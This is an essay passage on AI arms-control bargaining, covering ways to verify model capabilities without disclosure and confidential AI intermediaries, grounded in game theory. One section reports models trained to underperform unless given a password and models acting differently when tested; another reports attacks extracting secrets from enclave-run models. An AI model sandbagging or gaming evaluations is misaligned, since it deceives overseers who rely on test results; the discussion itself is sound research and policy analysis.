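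Suppose war is worth 0.3 to B, and the two states agree to ban a weapon and split the prize, with 0.6 going to A and 0.4 to B. Let t be A's openness, which is also the chance that B catches A cheating. If A would gain 0.2 by cheating undetected and lose 0.1 if caught, it complies only when the expected loss, 0.1t, is at least the expected gain, 0.2(1 − t). This requires t to be at least two-thirds. But openness also improves B's prospects in a war. If complete openness would raise the value of war to B by 0.12, B prefers the agreement as long as 0.3 + 0.12t is no more than 0.4, so any t between about 0.67 and 0.83 satisfies both states. If complete openness would instead raise the value of war to B by 0.2, t cannot exceed 0.5, and no level of openness satisfies both.

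Coe and Vaynman's own model runs over many periods and lets A expel the inspectors. In it, the two sides could always reach a deal if monitoring revealed nothing of military use, however tempting the banned weapon was. A method of proof that revealed nothing else would therefore be extremely valuable.

Iraq is a severe example of this problem. The security office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraqi officials mostly obstructed visits to sites connected with his safety. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, though Iraq no longer had any. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because its stocks of war material had run so low that an honest inspection would have shown France how little a British security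 guarantee was worth.

The United States and the Soviet Union did better with the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators had first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, then decided they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. They later devised a sensor for a missile factory that would detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

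Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that anything similar will work for AI. Their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) places AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are found throughout the economy. Inspectors who examine a leading AI model might learn its algorithms, its training data and what the armed forces do with it, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's army. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In another chapter of the book, Karl Mueller points out that openness can calm a rival's suspicions but also make it easier for the rival to attack. He lists concealment among the defences against a preventive attack on an AI project.

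The argument is convincing when inspectors have to look inside the model. But it assumes that verification would probably require a state to disclose such details, and several technical methods are meant to avoid this. Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies want customers. That expectation looks less reliable now that Anthropic has disclosed an internal model much more capable than anything it sells.

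### Testing a model without handing it over

The simplest method is to let a third party test the model and report the score. Testing costs far less than training, and it already works on leading models, as the British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed. The rival learns only the score, but the tester sees the model's answers and perhaps its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Coe and Vaynman note that a state may doubt the tester's impartiality or fear that its rival's spies will get inside the organisation. China would probably doubt the impartiality of a British institute.

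In a sealed test, the model stays with state A, which owns it. State A first gives state B a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string that would change if any weight were altered but that nobody can use to recover the weights. B hands over its questions only after receiving the fingerprint, so A cannot train the model to answer them. A then runs the test on computers with no outside connection while B's observers guard the room, and only the score is released. This costs little more than an ordinary test and would work for a model of any size. A learns B's questions, which may be revealing if they concern weapons. The main weakness is that B cannot tell whether the computers ran the model that matches the fingerprint, because weights, unlike a missile, have no size or shape that a sensor can measure from outside.

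Secure enclaves address this weakness. An enclave is a protected part of a chip that encrypts the data inside it, so that even the computer's owner cannot normally read them. The chip also uses a key installed by its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it ran. B could check the signature and learn, without seeing the weights, that a particular program had tested a particular model. Running a program in an enclave usually slows it only modestly, and companies can already buy suitable chips.

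But an enclave replaces trust in A with trust in the chip. According to Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a user has to rely on the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from things like timing or power use. The method also depends on particular graphics chips and does not work on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A blog post by the company noze, *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, says the protection declared for Nvidia's H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A business renting computers may be able to accept that risk, but in a test between states, A would have the chip in its own building and could have a national laboratory try to break its protection. China would also have to trust keys from an American manufacturer, or the United States keys from a Chinese one.

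Zero-knowledge proofs do not require trust in the hardware. They let A prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose A claims that X times Y equals Z. B can choose a random list of numbers r and check whether X(Yr) equals Zr, without repeating the full multiplication. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion, and a wrong Z would almost never pass. Practical systems use more elaborate checks of this kind, and mask the numbers with random values so that B learns whether the equations hold but not the numbers in them.

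These proofs now take much less time to produce. *Sable* (2026) describes one system, tested on a model with 32 billion parameters, and reports that another, FlashProve, has proved the output of a much larger model. FlashProve took 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token (a word fragment). An older system, zkLLM, took 30.2 trillionths, though on a slower chip. At FlashProve's rate, a single H100 chip could prove a model's answers to a 1,000-question test in about six and a half days, if the model used 100 billion parameters per token and wrote 10,000 tokens per answer.

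That estimate is optimistic, because FlashProve worked with only 1,024 tokens at a time and longer texts take more work per token. AI agents that write software or search for security flaws can get through millions of tokens. Song adds that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as the model takes to process its prompt, and that it proves a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. Song's own system checks random samples of the calculation that actually ran. Its main demonstration so far used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and one proof took about seven and a half minutes. Its default settings also let almost half of the computation be wrong, and cutting that to a tenth would make proofs take 6.6 times as much work. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a sampled proof for a model with 70 billion parameters, but from a single run.

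Developers can cut the computation much further by showing the checker some of the model's weights, as in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). A company might accept this more readily than a government. The other techniques can also be applied to models from outside the United States. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 that keeps its parameters hidden.

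For bargaining, B would want proof of a test score. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this. The owner fixes the weights, the auditor chooses the questions, and the owner proves the score without revealing the weights, though the auditor learns the model's architecture. For a model with 13 billion parameters and texts of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Leading models are far larger, so the system is promising but not yet a working way to test them.

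Cryptographers may also be aiming for more certainty than diplomats need. In Song's stricter setting, the chance of accepting a proof that breaks its thresholds is at most about one in a trillion, whereas B only needs a test that a weak A would fail a little over 70% of the time. Rougher proofs that take less computation might therefore be good enough. B would probably worry more about whether a test score helps predict how a war would go.

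### Proving that no stronger model exists

A can use any of these methods to show that it has a model at least as good as the one it tested, which is enough if A wants to look strong. The methods don't help A look harmless or show that it is respecting a limit on its models' capabilities, because A could submit its second-best model and hide its best one.

A could also make its best model underperform. Researchers have trained models to do badly on a test unless the prompt contains a secret password. A zero-knowledge proof of such a model's low score would be valid, even though the score understates what the model can do. Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, even if their developer did not intend it. Retraining the model to bring out hidden skills would require much deeper access, which brings back the risk of leaks.

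To show that it has no stronger model, A would have to account for all its computing power. Suppose A has a million chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and inspectors can account for 99% of them. If the missing 10,000 run at 40% of their top speed, they can complete 10^26 operations in about 290 days. According to Anthropic, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. A might not even need to train a model, because it could steal one and run it on a small number of chips.

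### Revealing secrets on condition

If A cannot prove its strength without exposing something else, it might still agree to disclose both under certain conditions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) analyses this with an example of two countries, A and B, that are close to war. B does not know whether A is strong, or which of two places is A's weak point. B would gain from a sneak attack on the right place but lose more from an attack on the wrong one, so it attacks neither. Inspectors measuring A's strength would also find the weak point.

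Suppose a successful sneak attack would leave A 0.15 worse off. If A is strong but reveals nothing, B makes the low offer, and A goes to war and receives 0.8 on average. If A lets the inspectors in, B offers 0.8 but then attacks the weak point, which leaves A with 0.65. So A keeps the inspectors out and goes to war.

In this example, A stays silent because proving its strength would also reveal a dangerous secret. Otherwise, economists might have expected A to open up through a process they call unravelling. The strongest party proves its strength to get better terms, then the next strongest does the same so that nobody takes it for weak, and eventually silence becomes a sign of weakness.

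DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution gives each side a device, such as a computer program, that can read the other side's device before acting. A's device discloses A's secrets only if B's device is committed to the agreed split and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise it discloses nothing and punishes B.

Their theorem says which outcomes such devices can sustain. Let x be the payoff that an outcome gives to a side with private information s. The devices can sustain any feasible outcome in which, for each side and every possible s,

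x(s) ≥ the most that side could expect if it broke the arrangement and the other side punished it.

The punishment is the harshest available, and the side that breaks the arrangement has to choose its move without learning the other side's secrets. The outcomes that meet this condition are exactly the equilibria, in which neither side can gain by switching to a different device. They include any peaceful settlement that wastes nothing and meets the condition. If the devices could not disclose secrets, an outcome would also have to leave neither side with a reason to lie about its strength. That requirement disappears here because the devices can disclose only the truth.

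The assumptions are demanding, since each side must be able to prove its private information, read the other's device and be sure that the device will control what the other does. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor AI systems had these abilities at the time of writing.

They do describe a program that would come close. Programs that simulate each other before acting could keep doing so forever, so theirs cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% if ε is 1%. A program may also expose its owner's secrets as soon as the other side reads it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that copies of two AI agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box, which would delete its contents if either copy tried to take out anything it was not allowed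 to.

States face a further difficulty because B cannot forget A's weak point. If B later replaces its device or its government, it may no longer keep its promise, but it will still know the weak point. Where possible, a zero-knowledge proof would be safer, because A could prove its strength without revealing the weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton find that this kind of partial disclosure is enough in some cases but not all.

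### Evaluators inside the companies

Two American companies now let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

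METR, acting as roughly the kind of third-party monitor that Coe and Vaynman describe, has already produced a useful estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Because Anthropic could redact the evidence behind the estimate, it revealed less than it would have by publishing everything.

Much of this depends on both sides being subject to the same laws. Anthropic can end METR's access and go to court if someone breaks a confidentiality agreement, while a Chinese inspector who learned an American company's methods could take them home. A leak to a rival state would also do more harm, because it could help that state plan an attack, whereas a leak to a competitor might shorten a company's lead by some months. Evaluators inside a company can report only on that company, but a rival government would want to know about every laboratory in the country, including secret military ones.

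Each country could instead use its own evaluators and send the results to the other, but B would again be relying on A's word. A joint test would be more convincing. Experts from both countries would choose the questions, each company would run them in its own country on a model whose fingerprint it had already handed over, and only the scores would leave the country. The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects could help the two governments agree on the questions, but he has not said they would share the scores.

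## Can a confidential AI intermediary find a deal neither side would reveal?

States that refuse to prove their strength to each other might still confidentially tell an AI intermediary the worst terms they would accept. The intermediary would then look for an agreement and reveal only its proposal.

### What the intermediary would do

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes one design in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. Each party would have its own AI delegate, which would read background documents and question the people it represents until it understood their priorities well. The delegates would then share information confidentially with a neutral intermediary, which would propose terms. Each delegate would bring these terms back to its party with an analysis of the trade-offs and of why better terms would be hard to get.

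Suppose state A is ahead in AI and state B is behind. They are discussing three measures: A would sell B advanced chips, B would admit inspectors to its data centres, and A would cap its largest training runs. Each side has privately scored how much better or worse each measure would be for it than no agreement. Each government would also lose some support at home by signing anything, so A will accept only a package worth at least 2 points to it, and B will accept only a package worth at least 1 point to it.

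| Package | Value to A | Value to B | Who would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | −2 | 5 | B only |
| Inspections | 6 | −3 | A only |
| Training cap | −5 | 4 | B only |
| Chip sales and inspections | 4 | 2 | both |
| Chip sales and training cap | −7 | 9 | B only |
| Inspections and training cap | 1 | 1 | B only |
| All three | −1 | 6 | B only |

Negotiating each measure separately would fail, because no single measure suits both sides. The intermediary would propose chip sales with inspections and disclose none of the scores. B would learn that the package is worth at least 2 points to A, but not that A cares so much about inspections that it might have conceded more to get them.

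An ordinary program could compare these seven packages, or the roughly one million possible with twenty such measures. Getting the scores is harder, because governments don't keep a table of what each concession is worth to them. A language model could work out the scores from documents and interviews, and this is probably the most useful thing AI adds to older kinds of computerised bargaining.

Forethought also proposes an AI auditor to check the agreement afterwards. The two sides would first agree on the questions, such as whether B had used its imported chips to train military models. The auditor would go through B's records and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would then give both sides a report with its answers and its view of how complete its access was and whether anyone had tried to mislead it, and delete B's data. If the report gave away nothing else, this would be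 close to the harmless kind of inspection that, in Coe and Vaynman's model, always makes an arms agreement possible. Forethought considers the auditor technically difficult, because the most useful versions need very high reliability, and guesses that legal and financial audits might come first.

### Why each side would still lie

The intermediary has to decide how to share the benefits of a deal, which gives both sides a reason to mislead it. Chip sales with inspections are worth 6 points in total, 3 more than the two minimums combined. Suppose the intermediary uses a cash payment to divide those 3 points equally, so that A gets 3.5 and B gets 2.5. If A falsely claims that it needs at least 3.5, the intermediary finds only 1.5 points to divide and gives A 4.25. If B falsely claims that it needs at least 3 and A is honest, B gets 3.5. But if both make these claims, their stated minimums add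 up to 6.5, and the intermediary reports that no deal exists.

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can fully solve this problem. They considered a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an object is worth to them, and who can't be sure in advance that a trade would benefit both. If both are free to walk away and nobody else puts in money, every procedure misses some worthwhile trades.

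Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, and if every worthwhile trade went ahead, the gains would average 1/6. An intermediary could get honest answers by charging the buyer whatever value the seller reports, and paying the seller whatever value the buyer reports. Neither could improve its price by lying, because its own report would affect only whether they trade. But the intermediary would lose money on every trade, and its loss would equal the entire gain from trade, or 1/6 on average.

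Without that subsidy, the best procedure lets them trade only when the buyer's value is at least 1/4 above the seller's. Since a gap of size d has a probability density of 1 − d, the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64.

The procedure achieves about 84% (27/32) of the possible gains, which total 1/6. It misses the 44% of worthwhile trades that are least valuable.

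A simple rule can reach this limit. Each side submits a sealed price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Buyers generally bid less than the object is worth to them, and sellers generally ask for more. In the equilibrium that reaches the limit, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer who values the object at 0.7 therefore bids 0.55, while a seller who values it at 0.5 asks for about 0.58, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a combined gain of 0.2.

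A more intelligent intermediary could not capture more than 84% of the gains, because of the revelation principle, which *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2011) applies to disputes between states. Whatever procedure two sides use, and however they bluff within it, an intermediary could produce the same outcome by asking them for the truth and then bluffing on their behalf exactly as they would have done. So if no scheme that relies on honest reports can capture more than 84% of the gains, no other form of negotiation can either. Even a superhuman intermediary would have to let some trades fail to make honesty worthwhile for both sides.

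Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do best by misrepresenting their position. It hopes for a design where lying rarely helps or doesn't help much, or where it is hard to tell when lying would help.

### When states can escape the limit

War always destroys something, so two states know that some settlement would be better for both than fighting, whereas a buyer and a seller may have no worthwhile trade to make. Whether a procedure can always find such a settlement depends on what the states are hiding.

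Suppose both states know that A would win a war with probability 0.6, but neither knows how much the other minds the costs of fighting. An intermediary can propose that A get 0.6 of what is in dispute and B get 0.4. A would expect 0.6 minus its costs from a war, and B would expect 0.4 minus its costs, so both should accept whatever those costs are. Neither has a reason to lie, because the proposal doesn't depend on what they report.

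The drawback is that a state gets nothing extra for being more willing to fight. Fey and Ramsay prove that if the costs of war could be as low as zero, any procedure that always avoids war must give A 0.6 on average, however willing A is to fight. A government that considers itself unusually willing to fight may therefore prefer a procedure that rewards this willingness, even at a greater risk of war.

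Secrets about strength are harder to deal with, because A's secret also affects what B can expect from a war. In the running example, war costs each side 0.1, and A would win with probability 0.9 if it is strong and 0.6 if it is weak. B thinks there is a 30% chance that A is strong, so it puts A's chance of winning at 69% and expects 0.21 from fighting. A procedure that always kept the peace would have to give a weak A as much as a strong one, or the weak A would pretend to be strong. But a strong A needs at least 0.8. That leaves B with at most 0.2, so B would rather fight for its expected 0.21.

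Fey and Ramsay show more generally that no procedure with voluntary agreements can rule out war if

total cost of war < (strongest A's expected chance of winning) + (strongest B's expected chance of winning) − 1.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 + 0.31 − 1 = 0.21, just above the total cost of 0.2. If war cost each side 0.11 instead, both would accept a split that gave A 0.795, so an intermediary could always keep the peace. Peace is easier to secure when war would do more damage, as with B's gamble on a low offer. In an AI race, much of what the two sides hide concerns their strength, so they probably face the harder version of the problem.

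### What confidentiality adds

A mediator may make war less likely even if it can't rule it out. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies two states that dispute a prize. Each is either weak or strong and knows only its own strength. The paper finds that the best mediator, who can only suggest a settlement, prevents war as often as the best arbitrator, who can enforce one once both states have agreed to take part. The mediator meets each side in private and sometimes proposes an equal split even when one side is strong and the other weak. The strong state then can't tell from the proposal that its opponent is weak, so it accepts terms it would otherwise reject.

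The same method works in the running example. The first case is an intermediary that asks A how strong it is and proposes terms that reveal the answer. Once B knows that A is weak, it will concede no more than 0.7, while a strong A needs 0.8. To stop a weak A from claiming to be strong, the intermediary has to walk away from a third of the negotiations in which A makes that claim. A weak A that lied would then get 0.8 two-thirds of the time and 0.5 from war the rest of the time. That averages 0.7, no more than it would get by being honest. Overall, war follows 10% of the time.

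An intermediary can do better by keeping B unsure whether A is weak. If A admits to being weak, the intermediary proposes 0.8 for A four times out of five and 0.7 the rest of the time. If A claims to be strong, the intermediary proposes 0.8 for A fourteen times out of fifteen and otherwise ends the talks. A weak A expects 0.78 whether it lies or not. When B sees a proposal that gives A 0.8, it should put the chance that A is weak at two-thirds. Fighting is then worth 0.2 to B, the same as accepting. The risk of war falls to 2%, and no procedure that relies on A to report its own strength can lower it further.

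For this to work, the intermediary must sometimes walk away from a strong A, even though B would gladly concede 0.8 if B knew A was strong. Otherwise, a weak A would always claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues warn that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to quitting. Software might keep that commitment better than a diplomat, since both sides could read the rule in advance and nobody could talk the program out of following it. However, the two governments could simply start another round, and if A expects them to, the threat to quit no longer deters a weak A from bluffing.

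B also has little reason to take part. If the intermediary walks away from a strong A with probability w, B can expect at most 0.2 + 0.15w. At w = 1/15, this is 0.21, the same as B would get from war. B could get 0.35 by making its own low offer and accepting a 30% risk of war. It can expect that much from the intermediary only at w = 1, when the intermediary always walks away from a strong A and the risk of war is again 30%. So if B can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, an intermediary that relies on what A tells it can't reduce the risk of war without leaving B worse off.

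Mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001 and in 46% of those from 1990 onwards, according to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite. But confidential messages may not be what makes mediators useful. In a draft from January 2010, Fey and Ramsay argued that two sides could achieve anything by talking directly that they could achieve through a mediator, because their incentive to lie to the mediator cancels out the advantage of having one. The published paper, *When is shuttle diplomacy worth the commute?* (2010), tested this on attempts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985. The evidence supported the prediction that passing on information has no effect when the mediator has no independent source of it.

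Hörner and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what states keep secret. States hide their costs of war in Fey and Ramsay's model, but hide their chances of winning in Hörner and colleagues' model. If this explanation is right, confidentiality helps with secrets about strength, which matter more in an AI race than secrets about costs.

An intermediary could do much more if it had information of its own. The limits above apply to claims it cannot check, but an AI system could also act as an auditor and check A's records before proposing terms. As with a test of A's model, even a fairly crude check could be enough, though it would be only as good as the records A let the system see.

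Each side would also need to believe what the intermediary reported. The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that a biased mediator can sometimes be more convincing than a neutral one. A mediator who wants only peace has a reason to tell B that A is strong even when A is weak, because the warning makes B concede more. B would take the warning more seriously from an ally, who wants B to get as much as it safely can. An AI intermediary might not need to be biased if B could confirm that its program reports whatever it finds. But if its developers had trained it to produce as many agreements as possible, B would have the same reason to doubt it as to doubt a human mediator who wants only peace.

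When talks begin, governments may not know what a settlement is worth to them. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, helping each gradually work this out in private. They show that this always allows an efficient settlement, while a one-step procedure does not always do so. This could matter for AI, since few governments can yet know what they would lose under a cap on training. It may help less if a government's own analysts have already worked that out.

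### How to build one

If the task is only to compare numbers, the two sides don't need an intermediary. Secure computation lets them calculate a joint result from inputs that each keeps secret. In one version, the first side writes the calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts it. The second side runs the encrypted circuit on encrypted inputs, and both learn the answer without seeing each other's numbers. They could use this method to pick the winning package from the table above.

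Running a language model this way is far too slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token with a 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. At that rate, a two-page proposal of 1,000 tokens would take about three and a half days.

A faster approach is to use the language model itself as the trusted third party, as Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*. The parties agree on the model, the prompt, the inputs they may submit and the outputs the model may give. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, have no way to send information out except through those outputs, and be good enough at the task for everyone to accept its answers. In one of their examples, research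 groups submit lists of their secret projects and learn only whether they are competing with each other. A secure enclave, the protected part of a chip described earlier, could run the model and let both sides confirm that it was the one they agreed on.

Restricting the intermediary's outputs limits how much it can leak. If it may only name one of the seven packages or report that there is no deal, it has eight possible answers, so each run reveals at most three bits of information. A free-text treaty draft could reveal much more, even through its wording.

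Even short answers can reveal a side's secrets if the other side can run the intermediary repeatedly. If A's secret minimum is a whole number between 1 and 100, B could find it in seven runs by changing its own demands and seeing whether the intermediary still proposed a deal. The system would therefore have to limit how many times each side could try.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because they depend on how a model behaves rather than on a mathematical proof. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, now a very old model, to check whether the colours on a graph followed a simple rule, it was right only 35% of the time. It did better when it wrote code to do the check. An intermediary could likewise use a language model to interpret what each side wants and leave exact calculations to ordinary programs.

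Sometimes one side has to reveal a secret before the other can judge a deal, a problem Arrow described. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor and an investor each send an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent discloses the invention, and the investor's agent can make an offer within a fixed budget. If both agents accept, the investor gets the invention and the inventor gets the money. If not, the enclave deletes everything.

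Suppose an invention would be worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the agents divide the gain equally, the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. Without the enclave, the investor could take the idea and pay nothing, so the inventor would keep it secret and get 40.

A slightly older paper, *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024), describes a simulated marketplace in which AI agents inspect information before deciding whether to buy it, and can then forget it. Inspection led to better results, though the models also showed biases that made them behave irrationally. Forgetting would help states too, because B's delegate, unlike its government, could forget A's weak point.

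Stephenson and colleagues also calculate how valuable a secret such a system can protect. They divide it among enclaves run by different companies, so that at least k companies would have to collude to steal it. If p is the chance of catching each company and C is the penalty, a secret of value V is safe when

V ≤ k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.5, a single company can safely hold a secret worth no more than the penalty C, while a secret that three companies would have to collude to steal can be worth 21 times the penalty. This is less reassuring for states, because a government that ordered its own companies to open their enclaves would hardly punish them for obeying, and if C is zero, no secret is safe under the formula. Dividing the secret between American and Chinese companies would help, because neither government could then recover it alone. But the AI agents would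 still have to read the whole secret in some enclave, presumably in one of the two countries.

### What tests have found

Duddu and He built a working version of the trusted-model idea. They ran three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in an enclave and attacked them to extract secrets. Without defences, the models leaked secrets in 49% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model and the task. They then trained the models to resist, and added a second model that checked each answer and had it rewritten if it leaked anything. With these defences, no more than about 5% of outputs leaked secrets on average, even though the attacks took the defences into account.

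A hospital might accept that rate for some purposes, but a state with its negotiating position at stake probably wouldn't. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The test also covered only secrets the data's owner had marked in advance, such as names and places. A minimum price is harder to protect, because an opponent may be able to infer it from the terms the intermediary proposes.

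The defences slow down responses. An answer that took 2 or 3 seconds took 11 or 12 with the check, and about 40 if it needed rewriting. Duddu and He also padded every answer to the same length, because the time a model takes to reply can reveal something about its inputs. They assumed that the parties trust the chip makers, and did not test attacks on the hardware itself.

An enclave is of little use if the delegates inside it still withhold information. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) had ten language models act as an inventor's agent and scored how much of the invention each revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt described no enclave and 0.45 when it merely claimed there was one. A successful security check raised the average only to 0.47, while a failed check cut it to 0.09.

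All ten models revealed less after a failed check. After a successful one, seven revealed more and three revealed less, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 71%. The models' response to the bare claim may be more worrying, since a rival could make that claim falsely. The experiment used no real enclave, and newer models may weigh the evidence better. Bottazzi and Park had earlier tried similar protection with AI players of the board game Diplomacy. The players formed fewer and weaker alliances, though Bottazzi and Park had expected stronger ones.

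### Would rivals trust it?

*LLMs as trusted mediators*, a forum post that proposes such a system for safety agreements between AI companies, argues that the parties would need to trust only the hardware and the code, not any person or organisation. But people and organisations make both. The doubts about foreign chips would extend to foreign models, and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Shumailov and colleagues note that a full check of what is running in an enclave requires an open model, which would let each side practise manipulating its own copy before the talks. Even if both sides could confirm that the agreed model ran, its developer could have trained it to favour one of them in ways that are hard to detect. Forethought thinks that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today and suggests starting where less is at stake. For instance, the United States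 and China could try it on their new incident channel. Each would submit a list of the incidents it would be willing to report and learn only which ones appear on both lists.

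## Does uncertainty that both sides share also block agreement?

Neither the US nor the Chinese government knows how fast AI will advance or how much military power it will bring, so even an intermediary with access to all their secrets would not find out. This shared uncertainty need not prevent a deal.

In the running example, state A knows whether it would win a war with probability 0.9 or 0.6. Suppose instead that neither state knows, because A's strength depends on whether a new AI system will work, and both think it has a 30% chance of working. Both then expect A to win with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. War still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so both would rather accept any settlement that gives A between 0.59 and 0.79 than fight. The bargaining range is as wide as it would be if both knew whether the system would work.

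Such a deal may later give one state a reason to fight. The range becomes 0.8 to 1 if the system works and 0.5 to 0.7 if it fails, and no single share falls in both. The two states could instead agree in advance that A will get 0.9 if the system works and 0.6 if it fails. A's share would still be 0.69 on average, and neither state would gain by fighting afterwards.

### When the two sides expect different things

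Now suppose that A puts the chance of success at 90% and B puts it at 10%. A expects to win with probability 0.87, while B thinks A would win with probability 0.63. A wants a share of at least 0.77, but B will concede at most 0.73, so no fixed share satisfies both.

Only a large disagreement blocks a deal. With these numbers, the two estimates of the chance of success have to differ by more than 67 percentage points. If A's estimate is 80% and B's is 20%, A would accept as little as 0.74 and B would concede up to 0.76, so a deal is still possible. But if success would raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1, a difference of more than 40 points would block a deal. So if states expect AI to transform the balance of power, a smaller disagreement about when it will do so can prevent agreement.

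Experts do disagree this much about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away. Part of the spread comes from their different definitions, and the rest probably comes from different readings of the same public evidence.

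States that disagree can sometimes bet against each other instead of fighting. Suppose a deal gives A a share of 0.9 if the system works and 0.6 if it fails, and A thinks the chance that it works is 90% while B thinks it is 10%. A then expects to get 0.87, and B expects to give up only 0.63. Each expects to do 0.1 better than it would in a war, though no fixed share would have been acceptable to both. The bet works only if both states can observe the outcome and the loser hands over what it owes.

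### Can rational states agree to disagree?

Smith and Stam's *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004) dropped Fearon's assumption that rational governments disagree only if they know different things. In its model, two nations start with different beliefs about who would win a war fought to the end, and they learn by fighting. One result is that a dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one.

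A prior is a belief that someone holds before seeing any evidence. Economists usually assume a common prior, so that two people who had seen exactly the same things would believe the same things. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, defended this convention against Smith and Stam. They argued that saying states fight because their priors differ explains little if those priors don't come from education, culture or experience, and compared it to saying that nations fight wars because they like to.

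They also showed that a common prior allows more disagreement than it seems to, because the same news can lead two rational states to different estimates. In one of their examples, six scenarios start out equally likely, and A would win a war in the first two. A knows that the true scenario is 2, 5 or 6, and B knows that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one in three. Then both learn that scenario 3 is false. A's estimate stays at one in three, but B's rises to one in two.

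An honest conversation would end the disagreement. If B announced an estimate of one half, and A knew how B sorts the scenarios, A could work out that B had narrowed them to 2 and 5. A would then rule out scenario 6 and also arrive at one half. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior cannot hold different estimates once those estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. But states bargaining over a prize have reasons to misreport their estimates.

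In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) took the argument further. Mutual optimism is the old idea that wars start when both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling. They used a dice game to show the difficulty with this idea. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Alice might play with a 4, since it beats more numbers than it loses to. But Bob reasons the same way and refuses to play with less than a 4, so her 4 can at best tie. Once neither will play with a 4, a 5 can at best tie, and once neither will play with a 5, two players with 6s would only tie and lose the fee, so nobody plays.

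Fey and Ramsay prove that war cannot happen in a game where the two states start with the same prior beliefs, war begins only if both stand firm, either can choose a settlement instead, and both know when war is about to start. Under these conditions, a rival's willingness to fight is bad news about one's own chances. The result still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as a habit of ignoring unwelcome information, but Fey and Ramsay concede that it does not hold if the states' prior beliefs differ.

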